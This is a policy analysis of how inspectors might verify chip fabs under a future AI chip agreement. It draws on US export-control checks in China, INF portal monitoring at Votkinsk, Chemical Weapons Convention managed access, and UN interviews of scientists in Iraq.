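In August 2025, BIS announced it would withdraw validated end-user status from foreign-owned chip plants in China. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix from the list on 31 December, along with a Dalian plant that SK hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose the status on the same day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. BIS called the programme a loophole and pointed out that no American-owned fab had the same privilege. It expected the change to add 1,000 licence applications a year.

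Samsung and SK hynix now need new licences every year to install American equipment. BIS said it would grant licences to keep existing fabs running, but not to expand or upgrade them. The 2026 licence for Dalian limited the quantity of equipment, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*. BIS says in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 that it now controls the capacity and technology level of the Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs in China.

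This is a kind of capacity limit, which BIS enforces by restricting the supply of machines, but a plant can get more out of each wafer without adding capacity. According to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes storage memory with about 200 layers and is switching to chips with 286. Samsung aims to produce 5,000 wafers of the new chips a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. It says the upgrade complies with American rules and adds no production capacity. But if the storage on each wafer rises in proportion to the layers, the same number of wafers will hold 43 per cent more. A limit on the number of wafers would not restrict this increase or the one from Huawei's switch to smaller dies.

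Samsung and SK hynix say they are upgrading their plants in China in close consultation with the US government. Reuters could not establish how many of the necessary licences they had received.

SK hynix also wants to expand its plant at Dalian, which has unused cleanroom space. According to Reuters' sources, the company will build a memory factory in the United States only if it may fill that space with American machines. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) puts the planned investment at about $45 billion for two plants in New York State. Executives from Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. In late October, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, still refused to allow more American tools for expansion, though the Commerce Department had not formally rejected the application.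 The two sides were also still negotiating the 2027 licence for equipment to maintain the plant.

### Ordinary end-use checks

For most exports, BIS relies on end-use checks. A pre-licence check establishes before shipment whether the buyer is genuine. For a post-shipment verification, analysts in the United States use trade records and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as intended.

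*Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), published in the Federal Register, requires an End-User Statement from China's Commerce Ministry for most exports to China that need a licence and are worth more than $50,000. According to GAO, the 2004 understanding on visits also requires these statements. The ministry therefore knows which companies hold the goods long before an American officer asks to see them.

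The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the number of post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
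| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The last column overstates the problem, because the total covers exports of every kind, most of them presumably harmless. But even the year with the most verifications had only 238, and those covered all controlled goods, of which chipmaking machines are a small part.

The increase in 2023 followed a change in the penalty for blocking a visit. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to add the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions a few months into that fiscal year, which must have made visits easier.

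Companies can also obstruct checks themselves. Export Compliance Daily reports that BIS gave evasion of end-use checks as one of its reasons for adding a group of 26 companies and people to the Entity List. If an officer cannot complete a check, for example because a plant restricts access, BIS rates the check "unverified" and should put the company on an internal watch list, so that its later licence applications get closer scrutiny.

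BIS has not always followed its own procedures. Of the 642 verifications approved over the five years, the auditors found 99 still open in the computer system. Nobody had made the visit for 23 of these, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. The other 76 had missed their deadlines for closure, and half of them had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list. The system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each case by hand. Management learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

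BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the finding that it had not taken adequate action, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. That is a fair point about enforcement as a whole, but the backlog was an American failure that better access in China would not have prevented. A body inspecting fabs would need to track overdue visits and findings that nobody had followed up.

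BIS also had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to the findings of a House bill reproduced by congress.wiki. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, and these officers carried out about 88 per cent of them. If there were 11 officers throughout, each averaged about 147 checks, or about three a week. That pace may leave enough time to find a machine and read its serial number, but not to audit a fab's wafer records. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), BIS asked for $239 million for its defence-related work, about twice the 2024 figure, partly to increase enforcement overseas.

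### The Select Committee on machines after their sale

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a 2026 report that the US government finds it very difficult to verify where a chipmaking machine ends up once it is in China. The report quotes a letter in which House members of both parties wrote that visits need advance permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by Chinese security personnel. Neither the letter as quoted nor the Inspector General's audit gives an average delay, so it is unclear whether waits of months are typical.

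The committee is also concerned about upgrades to machines that stay where they are. It cites a *Financial Times* report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs had upgraded older ASML lithography machines with parts from the secondary market and help from outside engineers. The upgraded machines performed well enough to sustain production of seven-nanometre phone and AI chips. An officer who found such a machine in the right building, with the right serial number, could pass it without noticing the upgrade. Inspectors checking a fab's capacity would therefore need someone who can recognise modifications, or a test of what the machine can print.

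The committee also cites the example of Huali Microelectronics, which Reuters reported was preparing a seven-nanometre line in Shanghai. The fab was not on the Entity List, and American allies had not restricted it. The committee warns that a fab like this may already have all the machines it needs by the time governments agree that it is advanced.

The committee's solution is the Match Act, a bill that would apply controls on the most important machines to all of China and prohibit servicing controlled tools in advanced Chinese fabs. By December 2026, Congress had weakened the servicing provision to require American permission for work on restricted machines instead of banning it outright. The weaker version may be better for verification, because a toolmaker applying for permission would presumably have to tell BIS which machine needs work and where it is, and its engineers would keep visiting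 the fab.

The committee wants tighter controls and cites the gaps as a reason. China's government rejects the controls themselves, calling them an abuse of national security to hold back Chinese industry. Neither position is much evidence of how well the visits work. BIS could help by publishing how long each visit took to arrange.

### Advance notice and the Chip Security Act

Another American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lists several acceptable mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the end-user's approved destination. These inspections would cover the places where the chips are used, mostly data centres, and not the fabs that make them.

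Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic". A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating items before they arrive, so Rehman argues that visits must be random or at very short notice. The word "periodic" would allow random visits but doesn't require them. Rehman has no legal background and did not research the bill deeply, but the argument does not depend on legal details.

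The formula for sampling chips also works for unannounced visits on random days. If a violation is visible on one day in ten, 12 such visits a year have a 72 per cent chance of catching it. If the company knew the dates, it could limit the violation to other days, and the chance would be close to zero. Choosing dates at random therefore helps only if inspectors give no notice, or less notice than the company needs to hide the evidence.

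The time needed to hide evidence in a fab depends on what is being hidden. Workers can take a carrier of wafers off the line within minutes. Removing a lithography machine is a much bigger job, and the fab loses production until the machine is running again elsewhere. The operator cannot hide a cleanroom at all. A visit that takes weeks to arrange could therefore confirm a fab's floor area and most of its machines, but it would reveal little about which chips the fab had been making. With three months' notice, the operator could stop starting unauthorised wafers when the request arrived and would have none to hide, because those already on the line would be finished before the visit.

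The Chip Security Act was close to passing in December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in November, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

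Even if the act passes, on-site audits may not follow. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require one of the mechanisms, and the department could choose location tracking instead. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips for government audits. The March version also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. Inspectors could compare it with a fab's shipments.

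### The price of a licence

Samsung and SK hynix accepted American reviews because they wanted American machines, so the United States can enforce its conditions without a treaty by refusing the next shipment. It can also punish its own suppliers. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million, the legal maximum, for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List.

The method is weakest at the fabs that matter most. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei, but that it granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. A company with no prospect of a licence has little to lose by refusing a visit. Stricter controls may slow SMIC down, but they also weaken its main reason to let American officials in, and that reason will weaken further as Chinese toolmakers improve.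 American officials have had the best access at plants owned by Korean and Taiwanese companies, which is weak evidence of how a Chinese state-backed fab would receive inspectors.

The United States can also change the terms when its interests change. It widened the validated end-user programme in 2023 and removed the foreign chipmakers from it two years later. It is now negotiating over machines for Dalian while pressing SK hynix to build factories in America. A state that accepted inspections under a treaty would want firmer terms, such as a fixed list of what inspectors may see and a procedure for disputes. In exchange, the inspectors could look at every AI chip the fab makes, including those made entirely with Chinese machines, which an American export licence does not cover.

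Export-control visits also give China no right to inspect American fabs in return, so it has little reason to make the visits quick or easy. Under a reciprocal agreement, each side would have to follow the rules it set for the other, including rules of negotiated access to protect trade secrets. For example, if the United States insisted on inspecting fabs in Shanghai with 24 hours' notice, it would have to let Chinese inspectors visit a fab in Arizona on the same terms.

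## Resident inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It also let each country's inspectors live outside one of the other's weapons factories. From July 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Ural Mountains, while Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Neither team could enter the plant it monitored.

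American negotiators wanted inspectors at Votkinsk to make sure that no SS-20 missile left the plant in an SS-25's canister. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 cm.

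Gate monitoring was added to the treaty late. Ritter, a former inspector, recalls in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* that the Soviets revealed the similarity only weeks before the signing. Earlier in the talks, the Americans had proposed monitoring the gates, and the Soviets had disliked the idea so much that they quickly agreed to give up all their SS-20s instead. The negotiators now revived the idea and left the technical details for later. The two governments did not sign a full set of procedures until December 1989, almost 18 months after the inspectors arrived.

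### What the inspectors could check

The treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed up to 30 resident inspectors at each plant. They could patrol the perimeter and monitor the main gate, called the portal, around the clock for up to 13 years. Each plant could have at most two other exits, where inspectors could install sensors.

The host had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile before it reached the portal. What happened next depended on the vehicle:

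- **Too small or too light.** The inspectors could weigh and measure it, but then had to let it go.
- **Large enough, but declared to contain no such missile.** If the inspectors could not rule out a banned missile by looking and measuring, the host had to show that none of the containers inside held one.
- **Declared to contain a permitted missile.** The inspectors could measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile inside.

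Opening eight canisters a year would have been a weak check without the X-ray images. Suppose 80 canisters left the plant in a year and ten of them held banned missiles. If inspectors opened eight at random, they would have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one banned missile. If only one of the 80 held a banned missile, the chance would be 10 per cent. The Americans therefore wanted to X-ray every missile that left.

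At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether a large load exceeded the dimensions of the first stage of the banned American Pershing II missile.

The task was simple but needed many people. American inspectors worked 12-hour shifts, so staffing one post around the clock took 14 shifts a week. If each inspector worked four shifts a week, a post needed three and a half people, and a team of 30 could staff at most eight posts. The actual number would be lower, because the American team also included technicians, linguists and cooks.

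### The dispute over X-raying missiles

The American X-ray machine, CargoScan, was ready for testing in January 1990. It measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage through the wall of the railcar. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about how the Americans would store the images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that the Soviets wanted to prevent the machine from photographing more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions.

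On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American site commander asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused because they had not accepted that the scanner was operational. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a climate-controlled building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the problem. On 9 March, the Soviets announced that they were taking the railcar away. The commander protested and used one of his rights to have a canister opened.

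In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, Lifflander (2015) describes how he and the other inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. The railcar then left without a scan, and two more followed that day. US Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister.

Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns but still let CargoScan take the measurements the treaty allowed. Inspectors were scanning missiles by the end of the month. Lifflander adds that the Americans classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which presumably made it easier to settle.

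Opening the canister gave the Americans good evidence about one missile, but they had no such evidence about the next two. Still, having a cruder check was useful when the two sides disagreed about the machine. An agreement on fabs should include a similar backup, such as a right to open a few wafer carriers by hand if the host disputes an automatic counter.

A nine-day hold would cost a fab far more than it cost Votkinsk, where the plant said it owed its customer $27,000 in fines for late delivery. The fab in the earlier example finishes 120,000 wafers a year, or about 3,000 in nine days, worth about $44 million at $15,000 each. Inspectors could reduce the cost by keeping a few sealed samples and releasing the rest, provided they could still trace the chips later.

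The two governments may have settled so quickly mainly because of politics rather than good procedures. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, concludes that success in resolving compliance concerns often depended more on politics than on technical matters. The most important factor was whether the parties still saw arms control as a way to protect their own security.

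### How the monitoring ended

The INF inspections were due to end on 31 May 2001, after the 13 years set by the treaty. Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reported that Russia would withdraw its inspectors from Utah, while an American team would stay at Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range missiles. Russia had the right to similar monitoring in the United States under START but had not used it.

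The last Americans left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. Russia insisted that the next treaty not include such monitoring, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* noted that Russia had no monitors in the United States. Russia had chosen not to send any under START, but by then the arrangement looked one-sided.

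Brookings' *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On* (2009) says the inspectors at Votkinsk had given the United States a good count of Russia's mobile missiles, which are otherwise hard to count because they move around. The weaker rule that replaced the inspectors, described in NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, required the two countries to notify each other within 48 hours when a missile or other item covered by the treaty left a factory.

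Gate monitoring at Votkinsk also could not have detected a missile built at another factory, such as the banned cruise missile that the United States later accused Russia of developing. After that accusation, both countries left the INF Treaty in 2019.

### Missiles and wafers at the gate

An SS-20 weighed about 37 tonnes, so the inspectors could ignore every vehicle too small or too light to carry one. Ten thousand bare dies of the H100's size weigh about 15 kg, which one person could carry. If inspectors at a fab ignored small loads, they could miss enough chips to break the draft agreement's training limit with little more than a day of computing.

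Fabs normally ship whole wafers, which are easier to control than individual dies. A wafer weighs only about 130 grams, but it doesn't fit in a pocket, and exit scanners could detect its shape. Packaging plants would need stricter searches, since a single tray of dies can be worth smuggling out.

Resident inspectors could count every wafer in a fab's legitimate shipments. At 25 wafers to a carrier, 120,000 wafers a year fill 4,800 carriers, or about 13 a day. Even a fab ten times as large would ship only five or six carriers an hour.

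Inspectors at Votkinsk also had to rule out only one banned product, which they could identify with a single measurement, whereas a fab may make hundreds of products. The nearest equivalent to the length of a missile stage is probably the size of the die, which can be seen from the grid of dies on the wafer. A wafer fits about 63 dies of the H100's size, or about 460 phone processors of 137 mm². A picture with half-millimetre pixels would be enough to tell these grids apart while showing very little of the circuits.

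Inspectors could use die size to choose which wafers to examine more closely. Die size alone can't identify AI chips, because some server and network processors are also large, and a designer can divide an AI chip into several smaller dies. Inspectors would then have to estimate the transistor count, as under the American foundry rule, or compare the layout with an approved design.

A fab also has more exits to watch. Chemicals, waste, test wafers and machines needing repair go in or out, and thousands of employees may change shifts every day. The protocol's limit of one portal and two other exits would require many fabs to reorganise their traffic.

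Reciprocity would be harder to arrange for chips than it was for missiles. The United States made no missile that required the same monitoring as the SS-25, so it offered the Magna plant for inspection, which had produced motors for the Pershing II. An exchange of visits between fabs in Arizona and Shanghai would leave out the most important fabs, which are in Taiwan. Including them would make the exchange look balanced, but TSMC would take most of the commercial risk because it has more advanced processes to protect than SMIC.

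It would be a mistake for an AI chip agreement to copy one of the INF Treaty's rules. If, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union had gone 12 months without assembling the similar-looking missiles, both countries would have lost the right to monitor the gates until assembly resumed. Inspectors would have to keep monitoring a fab even after it stopped making AI chips, because it could start again.

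### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors can verify some claims about a fab only by going inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for doing this without exposing unrelated secrets. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. A member can request a challenge inspection at any site, and the host can then use managed access to limit what inspectors see.

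Under the convention's verification annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object or room is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover, as the INF protocol also allowed.

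The rules limit what inspectors learn from samples. Normally the host's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch. The host can restrict the analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists and their breakdown products. Inspectors can then confirm that a plant is not making nerve agent, and the plant can keep the formula of its new pesticide secret.

The time limits protect both sides. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country and must let it into the site within 108 hours of its arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The host must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival. Inspectors can later check departing vehicles, but they cannot search people or private cars.

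Up to five days between notice and access would be enough time to remove a few carriers of wafers from a fab. Monitoring vehicles would help, but someone could still take wafers out in a bag or a private car. A fab agreement would need searches of people at the exits, or resident inspectors already on site when the request arrived. An 84-hour inspection would be long enough to count lithography machines and sample wafers, but not to follow one wafer through production.

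Sampling could work similarly. The fab's staff could load a randomly chosen wafer into a sealed instrument, and a computer could report only whether its pattern matched an approved design. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking some samples midway through production. Images of these samples would reveal more about how the foundry builds a chip than images of a finished die, so they would need more protection. A yes-or-no answer would also require a clear definition of an AI chip, whereas the chemical inspectors have a list of substances.

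No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so managed access has not been tested in the hardest cases. The many routine inspections of chemical plants are better evidence that companies can tolerate foreign inspectors. But these inspections rarely involve an accusation against the host, and most chemical plants have less to lose than a leading fab if inspectors briefly see their equipment.

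### What a chipmaker would shield

A fab's most valuable secrets include its process recipes, which specify the temperatures, gas flows, exposure doses and times for each of many hundreds of production steps. The fab also stores its customers' designs and has data on each product's yield. An inspector does not need most of this information.

| What the inspector has to establish | What to show | What to shield |
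|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Lithography machines and other limiting equipment, with exposures per wafer | Machine settings and the rest of the recipe |
| Number of wafers made | Wafer identifiers, carriers and stock counts | Customers and prices of unrelated products |
| Type of chip | Die size, transistor density and, for doubtful cases, a layout check | Full designs of phone and other processors |
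| Presence of an on-chip measure | Result of a comparison with the approved design | The design files and microscope images |
| Fate of rejected dies | Sealed stores and witnessed destruction | Test results that explain why each die failed |

Yields are the hardest item to hide. In the earlier example, the fab printed 7.56 million dies and the packaging plant mounted 4.45 million, so anyone with both numbers can calculate that about 59 per cent were usable. A rival could use this figure to judge the foundry's progress, and a customer could use it to bargain over prices. The inspecting body could keep the figures confidential and give member states only the number of dies it could not account for. Those states would then have to trust the body's calculations or send auditors acceptable to the host.

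An expert could also reconstruct much of the order of the process from the tracking log. To limit what the log reveals, inspectors could ask for only the entries from lithography, packaging and a few randomly chosen steps.

A recent case shows why chipmakers worry. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets from TSMC's two-nanometre process. One had left TSMC to work for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. According to prosecutors, he persuaded two engineers at TSMC to give him confidential technical material and photographed it, so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win orders from TSMC. Prosecutors sought prison sentences of up to 14 years, and in December 2025 they charged the subsidiary too. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence of confidential information reaching third parties.

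The alleged theft required only pictures of technical material, not wafers. An inspector might also learn something valuable just by reading a machine's screen. But the accused engineers had ordinary working relationships with TSMC, and a few dozen escorted inspectors would add little to the number of people who already see parts of its process.

Inspectors would be harder to punish, though. Under the INF protocol, resident inspectors had diplomatic immunity from prosecution, which only their own government could waive. The host could make that government withdraw an inspector who broke the rules, and could reject any proposed resident inspector. A chip agreement could use the same veto to exclude people who had recently worked for a competitor. But few people are experts on advanced fabs, so a host that rejected too many could leave the inspectorate short of qualified staff.

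The INF protocol's confidentiality rule also had a weakness. Inspectors could not publish what they learned without their own government's permission, even after they left the job. Ritter says the Defense Department objected when he used inspection reports in an article in 1991. After both countries abandoned the treaty in 2019, he considered himself free to use the reports and wrote a book based on them. Publishing 30-year-old daily logs from a missile plant probably did little harm, but a current process recipe might be worth billions. A fab agreement should require the host's permission for disclosure and state that the duty of secrecy continues after the agreement ends.

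### How much transparency a fab can afford

Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but the same information may help a rival. The severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond what it needs to, and what the other state can already find out by itself.

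The changes to CargoScan addressed the second of these factors, since both sides needed only the missile's dimensions. A fab could also benefit from the third. Rivals can already get transistor measurements from teardowns, so hiding them from inspectors would protect little. Teardowns reveal much less about recipes and yields, so the fab has good reason to shield both.

Harack and colleagues suggest that a method safe enough for armies and intelligence agencies could probably protect company secrets too. This seems plausible for the technology, but the incentives differ. At Votkinsk, the government that signed the treaty also owned the plant. A government might accept some risk to TSMC's trade secrets for the sake of its own security, while TSMC's shareholders would bear the losses from any leak. An agreement could include compensation, but it would be difficult to prove that a competitor's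 improvement came from an inspection.

If this problem is not solved, a treaty can end up without inspections. Harack and colleagues write that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification partly because of fears that inspectors would collect trade secrets from the civilian biotechnology industry. Countries agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had solved the verification problem for chemical weapons, which took decades.

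Harack and colleagues include human inspectors among the possible verification mechanisms, but also ask whether digital checks that protect secrets need people in the loop. In a fab, software could compare a secret layout with an approved one and then delete both, whereas an inspector would remember the layout. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and it would report only what it was designed to detect. A person might notice a new doorway or equipment missing from the floor plan. The Votkinsk dispute also supports keeping people on site, because the inspectors could still examine a missile while the two governments argued about the machine.

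### Cameras, resident staff and controlled exits

A fab's cleanroom would also limit what inspectors could bring in and see. A single particle can ruin a die, and a person in ordinary clothes sheds huge numbers of them. Everyone therefore wears a suit that covers nearly the whole body, and any instrument they bring in must be clean too. Wafers stay in sealed carriers except inside machines, so an inspector walking through the room would see almost none.

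The INF inspectors dealt with a milder version of this problem. The protocol required them to follow the plant's rules for controlled environments, with protective clothing supplied by the host. A photograph published by the Federation of American Scientists shows Soviet inspectors at Magna wearing anti-static suits to examine rocket motors. At Votkinsk, the Americans could open a missile canister in the climate-controlled building. A fab's portal could similarly include a small cleanroom with a wafer sorter, a machine that opens a carrier, reads the number on each wafer and closes it again. Inspectors could count and photograph wafers there without entering the main production area.

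Cameras are easier to keep in a cleanroom than people, and there is a precedent for them at missile plants. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* includes television surveillance at the portal in its equipment list. A camera aimed at one door or one stretch of overhead track reveals very little about the manufacturing process, but one that shows the whole room might record screens, maintenance work and the layout of the machines.

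| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Carriers passing a fixed point, and machines being moved | Contents of sealed carriers, and anything out of view | Low with a narrow view, high with a wide one |
| Resident staff inside | Undeclared machines, changes to the building and unusual routines | Most of what happens inside machines, and anything in rooms they cannot enter | High, because staff may see or overhear secrets |
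| Controlled exits | Wafers and machines leaving without a record | Chips stored inside the fab, and changes to an approved design | Low in the cleanroom, but with searches and delays at the gate |

Controlled exits seem the best place to start, because they are closest to what two hostile governments accepted for 13 years and keep inspectors away from the recipes. A few narrow cameras could watch the tracks to other buildings and the places where wafers enter storage. Inspectors would enter the cleanroom only for specific tasks, such as counting machines or taking inventory, and the fab could cover its screens first.

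Exit monitoring would not stop a state from filling a storeroom inside the fab with AI wafers and taking them out on the day it left the agreement. Monitoring at Votkinsk had the same limitation, since the Americans could not see how many missiles were inside the plant. Regular stocktaking would reveal a store of recorded wafers, and a surprise search might find unrecorded ones. The agreement could also require finished wafers to leave within a few weeks, which would make any large store suspicious.

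*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the two superpowers applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones, where more was at stake. Chip inspectors could likewise begin at the gates of packaging plants and older fabs. The first disputes over bag searches, delayed shipments and camera angles would then arise at plants with fewer secrets than TSMC's newest lines.

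## Interviewing employees, with evidence from the inspections in Iraq

Scher and Thiergart want fab inspectors to interview employees, who may know about unrecorded production. UN inspectors used interviews when they searched Iraq for secret weapons programmes from 1991 to 1998 and again in 2002 and 2003. Iraq was a hard case because its government had hidden whole programmes and its scientists had good reason to fear it.

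### What routine inspections missed

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and it was all there. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors' accounts balanced because Iraq had never declared the uranium for this work.

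After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider rights and created a commission, UNSCOM, to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. That year an Iraqi defector told the Americans about calutrons, large magnetic machines for enriching uranium. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted the programme in July. In September, inspectors in Baghdad found bomb-design papers and staff records that could show them whom to interview. Iraqi guards kept the team in a car park for four days to stop it from leaving with the papers.

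UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme partly by comparing officials' statements with foreign sales records. Companies abroad had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria. Officials said it was for hospitals, but hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that amount. In July 1995, Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents for weapons.

A month later, Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than half a million pages of documents and claimed that Kamel had hidden them on a chicken farm. It also admitted that in 1990 it had rushed to try to build a bomb with uranium from fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. Kamel told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which turned out to be largely true.

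### Private interviews in 2002 and 2003

The inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a new commission, UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM. Its head, Hans Blix, said that most of the earlier interviews had gone well, but that Iraqi officials in the room had clearly intimidated quite a number of people. Security Council Resolution 1441 therefore let inspectors choose where and how to conduct interviews, exclude Iraqi officials, and take interviewees and their families abroad.

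Inspectors needed names to choose whom to interview. Iraq listed about 400 people from its chemical, biological and missile programmes, while UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. The British government gave the inspectors a database of about 6,000 names, but the database had little on people who had worked on such weapons after 1991. A fab's operator might also leave people off a staff list, so inspectors should compare the list with payrolls, badge records and patents.

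The first interview took place in December 2002, according to UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* (2002). An IAEA team visiting Baghdad Technical University asked for a particular scientist and questioned him in an office chosen at random, with no cameras or recorders. The scientist asked for an Iraqi witness to join him. According to VOA, inspectors complained that everyone they had interviewed had made the same request. Blix suggested that people might want proof that they had told the inspectors nothing forbidden.

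On 6 February 2003, the day after US Secretary of State Colin Powell accused Iraq of hiding weapons, a scientist spoke privately with inspectors for three and a half hours. Saddam's science adviser said the scientist had agreed to the interview because of growing international pressure on Baghdad. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* described interviews with a senior scientist, a missile expert and a chemical engineer, each lasting two and a half to four hours.

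The change was small. By 18 February, UNMOVIC had held only three private interviews without a tape recorder, according to Reuters. UN News' *UN attempts to interview Iraqis, inspections continue* describes two people who had arrived at the agreed hotel with a companion and insisted on having him in the room. A biological scientist came alone but refused to talk in the way UNMOVIC proposed, UN News (2003) reported. By 7 March, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted its terms.

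The inspectors never interviewed Iraqi scientists abroad. TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported a plan to invite scientists to Cyprus, but *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003) reported that Iraq would not let them go. IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei wanted assurances from Washington that the scientists could get asylum or return home safely, according to Gulf News. Some American officials wanted to remove unwilling scientists by force, to which Blix replied, "We are not going to abduct anybody," as quoted in Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, the day before the war began.

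The UN published few details about the private interviews, so it is hard to tell how much they added. The IAEA's investigation of some aluminium tubes is better documented. The United States suspected that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for rockets. Inspectors visited the rocket factories, took samples of the tubes, interviewed staff and read the purchase contracts. They concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and a search after the invasion supported this conclusion. The staff's accounts were convincing because they matched the contracts and what inspectors saw at the factories.

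### When interviews find nothing

In January 2003, Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no "smoking guns", but that Iraq's declaration had gaps and many questions remained. According to MEED's *Blix and El-Baradei brief UN on weapons inspections process* (2003), ElBaradei pointed out that no scientist had yet spoken without an official present. Inspectors could not treat their failure to find weapons as proof that Iraq had none.

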